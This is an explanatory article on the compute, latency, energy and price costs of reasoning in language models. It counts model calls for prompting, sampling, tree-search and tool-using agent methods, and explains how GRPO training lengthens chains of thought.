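# The inference cost of reasoning in language models: model calls, latency and energy per decision

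## Model calls, tokens and the costs of a decision

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it receives, one small piece at a time. It can answer a question immediately, or it can write out its reasoning first, attempt the problem several times, search among partial solutions, or work through many steps with outside tools. Engineers call running a trained model *inference* and the computation this takes *test-time compute*. The inference cost of reasoning is the additional test-time compute that the longer methods require, along with the added delay, electricity and money.

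A language model can generate a lot of reasoning even for a school exercise. In a code sample in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the Gemini models, solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 takes a total of 1,525 tokens (units of text, roughly short words), 886 of them for reasoning that comes before the answer. The time and energy such reasoning takes depend on how many times the system runs the model for each answer, how many tokens each run reads and writes, and how much time and energy each token takes.

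### One prompt on its way through a server

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary of tokens by repeatedly finding the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text and replacing it with a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) demonstrate this in *Large Language Models* on the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab. Replacing it with d shortens the string to dcddc, and then replacing dc with e shortens it to ede. On English text from the internet, the procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

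Suppose a user types, "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left?" This prompt is about 20 tokens long. The server, a computer with one or more graphics processors (GPUs), first passes all the tokens through the model's layers together, in a phase called *prefill*. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which relates every token to the tokens before it. To do this, the layer computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The server stores them in the *KV cache* because the model uses them again for every later token. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

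The second phase, *decode*, generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each step takes in the newest token, compares it with everything in the cache, adds one key and one value per layer, and outputs the next token. Decode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each step uses the previous step's output as its input, so it can't start until that step has finished. For long outputs, decode therefore often takes up most of the total time, according to *SweetSpot* (2026), a paper on the energy efficiency of inference.

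Prefill and decode are also limited by different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the GPU reads the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory and applies them to the whole prompt, so arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, it reads the same weights to produce a single token. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, that means reading 140 gigabytes for every token of the answer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the arithmetic units sit idle during these reads. Prefill is therefore called compute-bound, and decode is called memory-bound.

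Servers reduce the problem by processing many requests at the same time. The number of requests in progress at once is the server's *concurrency*. All requests use the same weights, so a single pass over the weights can produce one token for each of 50 users, and each request accounts for a fiftieth of the reading. *FlashAccel* (2026) distinguishes these shared weights from the KV caches, where batching saves no reading because each request has its own cache. Under continuous batching, the usual scheduling method, requests can join or leave the group after any decode step without waiting for the slowest one to finish.

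The size of the cache limits how far this sharing can go. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 counts keys and values separately and a head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer. With 80 layers, 8 heads of dimension 128 and two bytes per number, typical of a 70-billion-weight model, each token occupies 320 KiB. The apple prompt fills about 6 MiB. A text of 128K tokens, about the length of a novel, fills 40 GiB, half the memory of a common data-centre GPU. One hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each would need nearly 1 TiB. A server that handles long chains of reasoning must therefore either accept fewer requests at once, which raises the cost of each, or spread the work over more hardware.

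Length has a further effect, because every decode step reads the entire cache. For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, Li and colleagues count the cached positions that decode reads as

T × S + T(T − 1)/2,

and the second term grows with the square of the answer's length. After the apple prompt, an answer of 50 tokens involves 2,225 such reads and an answer of 2,000 tokens about two million: forty times the text and some nine hundred times the cache traffic. For a request that has the server to itself this hardly matters yet, since 2,000 tokens of cache are less than a gigabyte beside 140 gigabytes of weights. At high concurrency, or at tens of thousands of tokens, it does matter, and the cost per token then rises as the text gets longer.

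If the user asks a follow-up question, the server can reuse the cache and run prefill only on the new tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this "append prefill". Reusing the cache saves a lot of computation in systems that call a model dozens of times on the same growing text.

### From prompting to trained reasoners

A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a prompt alone can elicit one. Their prompt contained a few problems solved step by step, followed by a new problem for the model to solve. One of their illustrations is a slightly longer version of the apple question. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model replied 27, in about 5 tokens. When the example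 included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9, in about 50 tokens. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the performance of the largest models, while models far below 100 billion parameters (weights) gained nothing. Length alone did not explain the gain, since having a model write a row of dots before its answer left accuracy about the same. In May 2022 another paper reduced the method to the instruction to think step by step, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes the later reasoning models as a specialised extension of that trick.

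Those later models, called *RL-trained reasoners*, learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought inside a single call. During training, the model generates complete attempts at a problem, or *rollouts*, and each update makes the kind of text that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and reported that accuracy rose with the time the model spent thinking. It hid the raw chain of thought from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model for anyone to download and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, produced 16 rollouts per question, and fixed rules rewarded a correct final answer in the required format without constraining the reasoning. As training went on, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for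 strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer.

Most leading models now reason by default or on request. Many have an *effort setting* that controls how much they reason, but the strongest models often no longer offer "none" as an option. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a request for GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning effort "none" returns an error. According to Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, reasoning is on by default from the Claude 5 generation onward, and developers cannot switch it off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, although the model may skip it for a simple request. Google Cloud lists "low" as the lowest level for its main Gemini 4 models and "medium" or "high" as the default. Together AI, which hosts models with downloadable weights, distinguishes those that always reason from those with an off switch or adjustable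 effort. Users of the strongest models can therefore often shorten the reasoning but not turn it off, and need a smaller or older model to get an answer without reasoning.

### Queries, calls and decisions

Published cost figures measure different things under similar names. A *user query* is what a person submits. A *model call* is one request to the model and the text it returns. A *decision* is one answer or action that the user, or the system around the model, needs. In the simplest case, the apple question with a direct reply, one user query leads to one model call and one decision.

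A single query or decision takes more than one model call when the model uses a tool. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The first call returns some reasoning and a request to look up the weather. The user's software performs the lookup and sends the result back, and a second call turns it into a sentence. Repeated sampling adds more model work per decision. When OpenAI had o1 settle each AIME problem by consensus among 64 samples, every submitted answer took 64 complete generations. A commercial product may do something similar without showing it to the user. In the "pro" mode of recent models, OpenAI bills for all the model work that went into the final answer.

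A single query can also involve many decisions. When a programmer asks an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) to repair software, the agent must decide which files to open, what to change and which tests to run. The energy literature mostly reports figures "per query", meaning per user query. Such a figure may cover one call or a hundred, so readers need the number of calls and tokens to compare it with a figure for a single call.

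### Energy, latency and price

Three quantities make up the cost of a decision, and each needs its own sum. Energy adds up over everything the hardware does:

energy = sum over all calls of (input tokens × energy per input token + output tokens × energy per output token).

The total work behind a decision must include model calls whose output does not appear in the answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, split this work into generation and evaluation, which includes scoring the candidate answers, controlling the procedure and making the final choice. They also count discarded text. Two methods that each draw 20 samples can therefore require different amounts of work, for instance if one also compares every sample with every other. Energy per token is an average that holds for a particular model, machine, text length and concurrency. It also depends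 on the *measurement boundary*, meaning whether the figure covers the chip alone, the whole server, or the data centre with its cooling.

Electrical energy is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. A watt is one joule per second, so 1 Wh is 3,600 joules (J). A ten-watt LED lamp uses 1 Wh in six minutes.

Latency, the time from question to answer, does not add up over all calls, because some of them can run side by side. Hariri and colleagues accordingly keep it out of their sum and recommend reporting it separately. What counts is the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another:

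latency = sum over the calls in that chain of (waiting time + prefill time + output tokens × time per output token),

plus the time that any tools in the chain take. The number of tokens and calls that must follow one another is the *serial depth* of a decision. A chain of thought adds to it with every token. Sixty-four samples in parallel add no more than the longest of them does, provided the server has room.

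Price follows the provider's list:

price = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

*Reasoning tokens*, the tokens of the chain of thought, are billed as output even if the provider hides them or shows only a summary, as Anthropic does. In an example from the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a reply of 300 tokens after 3,000 reasoning tokens is billed as about 3,300 output tokens. The length of the visible answer is therefore a poor guide to its cost. Output tokens also cost more than input tokens. In a GPT-5 price list, since superseded, that a user copied into the thread *How much does reasoning cost?*, a million input tokens cost 1.25 dollars and a million output tokens cost 10 dollars. Input still in the server's cache cost a tenth of the normal input price.

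The three sums are not interchangeable. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, note that researchers measure computation budgets variously in arithmetic operations, running time or tokens, and a method can use little by one measure and a lot by another. Many studies compare computation with accuracy by drawing a *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option beats on both. Changing the measure of computation can change which options lie on the frontier.

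### A worked example

This example uses invented, round figures. A prompt has 200 tokens. The server uses 0.1 J for each input token and 1 J for each output token. It takes 0.1 seconds for prefill and 0.02 seconds for each output token, and it has no queue. The provider charges 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. The direct answer has 20 tokens, and the reasoned answer has the same 20 tokens after 1,980 tokens of reasoning.

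| | Direct answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 20 | 2,000 |
| Energy | 20 J + 20 J = 40 J (0.011 Wh) | 20 J + 2,000 J = 2,020 J (0.56 Wh) |
| Latency | 0.1 s + 0.4 s = 0.5 s | 0.1 s + 40 s = 40.1 s |
| Price | 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 cents | 0.04 + 2 = 2.04 cents |

The output is 100 times as long, but energy rises about 50-fold, latency 80-fold and price 34-fold, because reading the prompt adds the same amount to both columns and makes up a different share of each total. If the system instead generates five reasoned answers in parallel and takes the most common one, energy rises to 10,100 J (2.8 Wh) and price to 10.2 cents, while latency stays near 40 seconds. Generating the five answers one after another would take over three minutes, with no change in energy or price.

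## How many model calls each reasoning procedure makes

The simplest procedures make one model call per decision, and the most elaborate make hundreds. The total number of calls affects energy use and price, and the number that must run in sequence affects latency. Each generated text counts as one call here, even if an interface returns several for a single request, because the server has to decode each one separately.

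### One call or two

A direct answer takes one model call. A chain of thought also takes one if the prompt contains worked examples, as with the apple question, because the examples show the model how to format its final answer. In that case, the chain of thought uses more tokens than a direct answer but no additional calls.

Chain-of-thought prompting without examples, which relies on an instruction to think step by step, originally took two calls. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), the model first receives the question with this instruction and writes its reasoning, which doesn't have to end in a fixed format. The system then sends back the question and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "The answer is", which the model completes. The second call has to wait for the first, but it generates only a few tokens. Later models can follow an instruction about the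 answer's format, which makes the second call unnecessary.

### Sampling many attempts

In *self-consistency*, the system calls the model N times with the same question and returns the most common final answer. The model samples each token at random, weighted by probability, because always picking the most probable token would produce much the same reasoning every time. The N calls can all run in parallel. A program extracts the final answers from the chains of thought and counts them, which needs no further calls.

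Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 samples per question and kept the most common answer. On GSM8K, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. With the same 40 calls, the accuracy of a much smaller model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its reasoning did not help (74.1%), because the model assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong chains. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for essays, where 40 samples on the same subject would all differ and produce no majority.

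*Best-of-N* replaces the vote with a verifier, a model that scores each attempt, and returns the highest-scoring one. If the verifier reads one attempt at a time, the procedure makes 2N calls in two parallel rounds. The scoring calls can take little compute, since they read a whole solution but may write only a number. Before self-consistency, the best GSM8K result that Wang and colleagues cite came from a verifier. A version of GPT-3 trained on the task reached 35%, and a second model of the same size, trained to check its solutions, raised this to 55%.

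A system can also check a solution before it is complete. *PlanGEN* (2025), a planning framework, uses three calls to extend a solution path: one to write the next step, one to rate it, and one to check whether the solution is complete. With a search width of ten, it makes at most 30 calls per problem.

### Revising and debating

In *self-refinement*, the model drafts a single answer in one call, criticises it in a second and rewrites it in a third. R rounds of criticism and rewriting take 1 + 2R calls in total, or 1 + R if one call does both. Each call needs the previous call's output, so the calls cannot run in parallel.

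*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) tested refinement on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the puzzles with a direct answer and 27% with up to ten rounds of revision. It tried again only when a program found its equation wrong, and most questions have no such checker.

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the question independently. In each later round, every agent reads all the answers from the previous round and writes a new one. A debate with A agents and R rounds takes A × R calls, and the calls within a round can run in parallel. Three agents and three rounds therefore take nine calls in three sequential steps. As agents are added, the number of answers read grows faster than the number of calls, because each agent reads A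 answers in every round after the first. Over three rounds, ten agents make 30 calls and read 200 answers.

### Tree of Thoughts, call by call

*Tree of Thoughts* divides a problem into steps and searches among alternatives at each step. A "thought" is a piece of text large enough to judge, such as an equation or a short plan. The model generates k possible thoughts, evaluates them, keeps the b most promising and continues from those until it reaches depth D.

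One of the tasks that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 was to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. The search had depth 2, five candidates per step, a breadth of 1 and five votes per step:

1. Five calls each write a short plan for the passage.
2. Five calls each read all the plans and vote for the best.
3. Five calls each write a passage from the winning plan.
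4. Five calls each read all the passages and vote for the best.

That makes 20 calls. The five in each step can run together, so only four have to follow one another. For a search with v votes per step, the general formula is

calls = k × [1 + b(D − 1)] + v × D.

The bracketed term is the total number of starting points, with one at the first step and b at each later step. Here it gives 5 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 20.

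At 2023 prices, the tree search cost 32 cents per passage and generated about 4,000 tokens, while a chain of thought cost 7 cents and generated 900. GPT-4 rated the tree-search passages 7.56 out of 10 for coherence and the chain-of-thought passages 6.93. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, human readers preferred the tree-search passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times. However, a much simpler procedure, which refined a direct draft up to five times, did at least as well on this task, scoring 7.67.

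The Game of 24 needs far more calls. The search had three steps, one for each equation, and kept the five best states. One call proposed several next equations for a state, and three further calls judged each proposal as sure, maybe or impossible. If every proposal call lists m equations, the total is

(1 + 3m) × (1 + 5 + 5) = 11 + 33m.

If we assume eight equations per call for illustration, the total is 275 calls, including 264 evaluations. Only six calls must run one after another. Published counts vary. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) lists an average of 109.1 queries per puzzle for this method in its results but gives a figure of several hundred in its text.

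GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles with the tree search. A single chain of thought solved 4%, and 100 chains produced at least one correct solution for 49%. The tree search generated fewer tokens than the 100 chains (5,500 against 6,700) but cost more (74 cents against 47), because each of its many short calls included a prompt. *Algorithm of Thoughts* reports 13,900 prompt tokens per puzzle for the tree search, which fits the price better than the 1,400 in the original paper. Most calls are evaluations, so a cheaper model can do much of the work. Success fell only to 64% when GPT-3.5 evaluated and GPT-4 proposed, but it fell to 31% when the roles were reversed.

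For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search, which follows one line of guesses until it fails and then backs up. At each state, the search made five proposal calls and checked every unfilled clue, for up to 100 steps. It got 60% of words right, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought. Easier problems leave less room for improvement. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a two-step tree search scored 90%, compared with 86% for a chain of thought.

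A model can also carry out a search within a single call. *Algorithm of Thoughts* gives the model examples of complete searches, including dead ends, and the model then writes out its own search as one text. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 71% of puzzles in one call, while Tree of Thoughts solved 69% in the same comparison. The number of calls fell more than a hundredfold, but the number of generated tokens fell only from 5,500 to about 1,000, and the model still has to generate those one after another.

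### Agents that use tools between calls

*ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting, repeats the loop from the Paris weather example. The model writes a thought and requests an action, and the next call receives the result along with everything before it. An agent that uses tools U times, once per turn, makes U + 1 calls because it needs a final call to give the answer. The calls must run one after another, since each call after the first needs the previous tool's result.

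Each call also takes in the whole history again. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and every turn adds another 1,000. Four calls then take in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, or 10,000 in total, although the final input is only 4,000 tokens long. For a prompt of P tokens and h new tokens per turn, the total input is

(U + 1) × P + h × U(U + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the number of turns.

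*Reflexion* adds repeated attempts. After each failed attempt, one call writes a short account of what went wrong, which is included in the prompt for the next attempt. M attempts take M(U + 1) calls plus M − 1 calls for reflection, all in sequence. The procedure needs some sign of failure, such as a failed program test.

*Language Agent Tree Search*, or LATS, combines all of this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, describe six operations:

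1. *Selection* moves down the tree of past attempts to a promising state.
2. *Expansion* makes k calls to propose actions from that state, and the tools carry them out.
3. *Evaluation* makes k calls to score the resulting states.
4. *Simulation* repeats expansion and evaluation from the best new state until the attempt ends.
5. *Backpropagation* updates the average result of every state along the way.
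6. *Reflection* makes one call to explain a failed attempt.

Selection and backpropagation are arithmetic and need no model call. At each level, selection picks the state s with the highest value of

V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the average result of attempts through s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(p) is the number of visits to the state before it, and w is a weight. The first term favours states that have led to good results, and the second favours states that the search has rarely tried.

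Each candidate state takes one call to propose and one to score, so an attempt that passes through D levels with k candidates at each takes up to 2kD calls, plus one for reflection. With five candidates, four levels and 50 attempts, the maximum is 50 × 41 = 2,050 calls. Most searches stop much earlier. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, successful searches with these limits on candidates and attempts opened 66.65 states on average and used about 173,000 tokens. At two calls per state, that is about 133 calls.

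GPT-3.5 answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with ReAct, 38% with fifty ReAct attempts per question, 51% with Reflexion and 63% with LATS. But the agents received feedback on whether their answers were correct, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't give. LATS also has to return to earlier states, which is easy after a Wikipedia search but impossible after sending an email. The search adds little where a simpler procedure already does well. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 reached 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS.

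| Procedure | Calls per decision | Calls that must follow one another | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, or chain of thought | 1 | 1 | 1 call |
| Chain of thought with separate answer extraction | 2 | 2 | 2 calls |
| Self-consistency, N samples | N | 1 | N = 40: 40 calls |
| Best-of-N with a verifier | 2N | 2 | N = 10: 20 calls |
| Self-refinement, R rounds | 1 + 2R | 1 + 2R | R = 2: 5 calls |
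| Debate, A agents and R rounds | A × R | R | A = 3, R = 3: 9 calls |
| Tree of Thoughts with voting | k[1 + b(D − 1)] + vD | 2D | k = 5, b = 1, D = 2, v = 5: 20 calls |
| ReAct, U tool uses | U + 1 | U + 1 | U = 3: 4 calls |
| Reflexion, M attempts | M(U + 1) + M − 1 | M(U + 1) + M − 1 | M = 4, U = 3: 19 calls |
| LATS, M attempts | up to M(2kD + 1) | up to M(2D + 1) | M = 50, k = 5, D = 4: up to 2,050 calls |

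### Measured calls and latency

The formulas don't give the number of turns and attempts a typical question takes. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* for chain of thought, ReAct, Reflexion, LATS and LLMCompiler. In LLMCompiler, the model plans several tool uses in one call, so that independent tools can run at the same time. The four benchmarks were HotpotQA, the shopping simulation WebShop, the mathematics benchmark MATH, and HumanEval. They left out combinations of method and benchmark that did not fit, such as chain of thought on WebShop, where the model has to click through pages. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia A100 GPU and, for some experiments, the version with 70 billion weights on eight of these GPUs.

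Chain of thought made one model call per request. The tool-using agents averaged 9.2 times as many, and LATS, one of those agents, averaged 71.0 calls. The 9.2 figure cannot be a plain average over all four tool-using procedures, because LATS alone would raise that average above 18. It may be the average for the other three.

On average, model calls took 69.4% of the total time and tools took 30.2%. The share depends heavily on the tool. A page of the simulated shop loaded in about 20 milliseconds, while a request to Wikipedia took 1.2 seconds. The GPU was idle during slow tool calls, and on HotpotQA and MATH its idle time reached up to 54.5%. LLMCompiler starts tools while the model is still planning, but the two overlapped for only 18.2% of its running time.

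ReAct's latency also varied more between requests than an ordinary chatbot's. ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, represented single-call chat in the comparison, and most of those replies finished within 9.7 seconds. ReAct's times had a much longer tail because some questions need many more turns than others.

### Throughput and prefix caching

While one request waits for a tool, the GPU can work on others. When Kim and colleagues ran ReAct on HotpotQA one request at a time, the server completed 0.10 requests per second. With many requests in progress, it completed 2.6 per second, while average latency about doubled. On WebShop, where tools are fast and the GPU is idle less, throughput rose from 0.19 to 1.2. The same server could handle 6.4 chatbot requests per second, so one HotpotQA request used about as much capacity as two and a half chatbot requests, and one WebShop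 request about as much as five.

These figures depend on *prefix caching*, also called prompt caching, which lets the server reuse the KV cache for any new request that begins with exactly the same tokens, not only for follow-up questions. The stored values for each token depend on the tokens before it, so if one early word changes, the server has to recompute everything after it. In the example of four ReAct calls, caching reduces the input tokens the server has to process from 10,000 to the 4,000 distinct ones.

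Kim and colleagues found that, for a single agent request, caching cut prefill time by 60.1% on average but total model time by only 15.7%, since decode takes up most of the total. The gain was much larger on a busy server, where a long prefill delays other requests' decode steps. Caching raised ReAct's throughput 5.62-fold, compared with 1.03-fold for the chatbot, whose requests have little text in common.

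A tool-using agent needed on average 3.0 times as much KV cache as a chain of thought, and up to 5.4 times as much. In LATS, parallel branches start from the same history, and storing that history once reduced memory use by 64.8%.

### Accuracy against time

In all the procedures, accuracy rose with additional computation, but the gains shrank. Kim and colleagues increased the number of reflection rounds in Reflexion on HotpotQA. Raising the time per question from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds added four percentage points of accuracy. Starting from 56.0 seconds, the same gain took another 269.5 seconds, 31 times the earlier increase.

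Much of the waste came from a few questions. When the researchers raised the maximum number of ReAct turns, accuracy and average latency levelled off, but the latency of the slowest 5% of requests kept growing. These requests used every available turn and rarely ended in a correct answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the total time, up to a point, because the agent needed fewer turns even though each call was slightly longer.

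Wider search did better than longer search. When LATS considered 16 candidates at each expansion instead of one, accuracy rose by 14.4 points and latency fell by 196.3 seconds, because the search found a good path sooner. But the wider search also made more simultaneous calls, which a busy server may not have the capacity for.

### The energy of one agent request

For the energy measurements, Kim and colleagues chose the settings of Reflexion and LATS with the highest accuracy on HotpotQA and compared them with a single chatbot reply:

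| Model and procedure | Accuracy | Latency | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, chatbot reply | – | 4.2 s | 0.32 Wh |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 41.5 Wh |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 s | 22.8 Wh |
| 70B, chatbot reply | – | 6.4 s | 2.55 Wh |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348.4 Wh |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158.5 Wh |

The choice of procedure mattered more than model size. LATS on the small model was more accurate than Reflexion on the large one and used about a fifteenth of the energy. The difference between the two LATS results is too small to be meaningful, since each setting ran on only 50 questions.

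Eight GPUs used 348 Wh to run Reflexion on one request, with no other users on the machine. That is an average of about 1,740 watts over 720 seconds, or 218 watts per GPU. Power during the chatbot reply was nearly as high, at about 1,430 watts, so the 136-fold difference in energy comes mostly from the 113-fold difference in time. The measurement excludes the rest of the server and the cooling. It was also taken at a setting where the accuracy curve has flattened and the last few points of accuracy take the most energy.

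A busy server would use much less energy per request. In the throughput test with the 8B model, overlapping requests let one GPU complete about 25 times as many ReAct tasks per second, and its power draw cannot have risen nearly that much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this effect when they scale their figures up. They calculate that Reflexion on the 70B model would need about 1 gigawatt at 71.4 million requests a day, and nearly 200 gigawatts at 13.7 billion, the number of daily Google searches. They consider these estimates conservative because commercial models are larger and data centres need power for more than GPUs. But the estimates assume that every request has eight GPUs to itself, which no commercial service could afford, so the ratios between procedures are more informative than the absolute power figures.

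### Call counts in newer agents

Many commercial systems keep the number of calls low by fixing the steps in advance. *Aragog* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied such workflows, including one that drafts, criticises and refines an answer and one that turns a question into a database query. A request took 5.2 model calls on average, which accounted for 79.4% of the latency. Software that calls a model inside a simulation can make thousands of calls. In *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026), a system that requested a new forecast in every simulated future made 7,191 calls per episode, though most of them repeated an earlier query.

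Coding agents lie in between, and their number of calls is harder to predict. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with two downloadable models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on tasks ranging from data analysis to software repair. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the agent averaged between 12 and 62 turns, or rounds of tool use, per task. The number of model calls is higher, because when the agent started a second agent, the researchers counted that subagent's whole run as part of a single tool use.

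Such agents rely on prefix caching even more than ReAct did in the earlier tests. On software repair tasks, the accumulated text averaged 69,000 to 80,000 tokens. Between 84.6% and 99.5% of input tokens came from the cache, so decoding took 91.0% to 98.6% of model time. If many agents with long histories share a server, their caches may not all fit in its memory, and the server then has to reprocess the histories.

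Reasoning within each call can reduce the number of calls. On ADE-Bench, a set of data analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 108.8 turns per task with reasoning off and 18.0 with it on. Yuan and colleagues traced much of the difference to failed edits. Without reasoning, 95.4% of the model's 2,757 attempts to edit files failed, and it often just tried again, in one task for 786 turns. No other combination of model and benchmark failed this badly, and the gap was smaller for Qwen. With reasoning on, however, reasoning tokens made up 46% to 68% of the tokens Gemma wrote.

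## How reinforcement learning lengthens the reasoning in a single call

Self-refinement, debate and tree search all check a model's work by calling the model again. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning does much of this checking and searching in a single chain of thought, within one call. It tries an approach, checks the result, and backtracks to try something else when it finds an error. It doesn't need an outside program to control when it criticises or branches, or worked examples of a search in its prompt.

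Doing all the reasoning for a decision in a single call means the server processes the prompt only once. But the model has to generate that reasoning in sequence, whereas most of the calls in a tree search can run in parallel.

### The training loop

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to continue text but had no further training as an assistant. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step had four parts:

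1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts in total.
2. A program scored every rollout. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known solution, and for a programming problem, it ran the code against a set of tests. Using the required format earned a separate reward.
3. The program compared each rollout's reward with the average for the 16 answers to the same question.
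4. An update to the weights made the tokens of above-average answers more likely and the tokens of below-average answers less likely.

The comparison with the group produces a number called the *advantage*. For answer i with reward rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model answers the apple question 16 times. Four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

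Two safeguards keep the model from changing too quickly. The update ignores changes in probability beyond a set limit, and a penalty grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

The group average replaces the second model used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. That model is usually about as large as the first and is trained to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is especially hard for long reasoning, because the first model may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO does not need the second model, but it does need many complete answers to every question. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

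### Why the answers get longer

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the number of tokens. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it writes 500 tokens and 52% of the time when it writes 5,000. The average rewards are 0.50 and 0.52, so training favours the longer answer, even though it uses ten times as many tokens to gain two percentage points of accuracy. Developers can subtract a penalty for length from the reward, but DeepSeek did not do this for R1-Zero.

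GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains one check that found an error and three pointless ones, the update makes all four more likely.

Checking and backtracking raise the reward because a model that catches its own mistake can still reach the right answer. In an example DeepSeek gives from partway through training, the model squares both sides of an equation with nested square roots, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and begins to re-examine its steps. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the model's reasoning during training.

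Reinforcement learning made remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" more frequent, but R1-Zero's base model already wrote them before that training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and found such remarks in some of its answers.

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer throughout training. DeepSeek limited each response to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Part of the jump may come directly from the higher limit, since a response cut off before its final answer earns no reward for accuracy.

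Liu and colleagues compared the finished R1-Zero with its base model on the MATH problems. The average correct answer grew about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters, and so did the average wrong answer, from 1,039 to 8,206. Such models typically produce a little over three characters per token, so the average correct answer grew from roughly 200 tokens to 1,500.

Self-reflection did not reliably make answers more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work, and compared the answers that contained self-reflection with those that didn't. For nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. But the comparison may understate the value of self-reflection, because a model is more likely to reconsider an attempt that is already going badly.

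The final R1 model also learned from long answers. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples for a later stage of R1's training. Most contained the reasoning that had led an earlier version of the model to a correct answer. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens and the programming examples 7,436, compared with 1,419 for general subjects such as writing and factual questions.

### Length as a side effect of averaging

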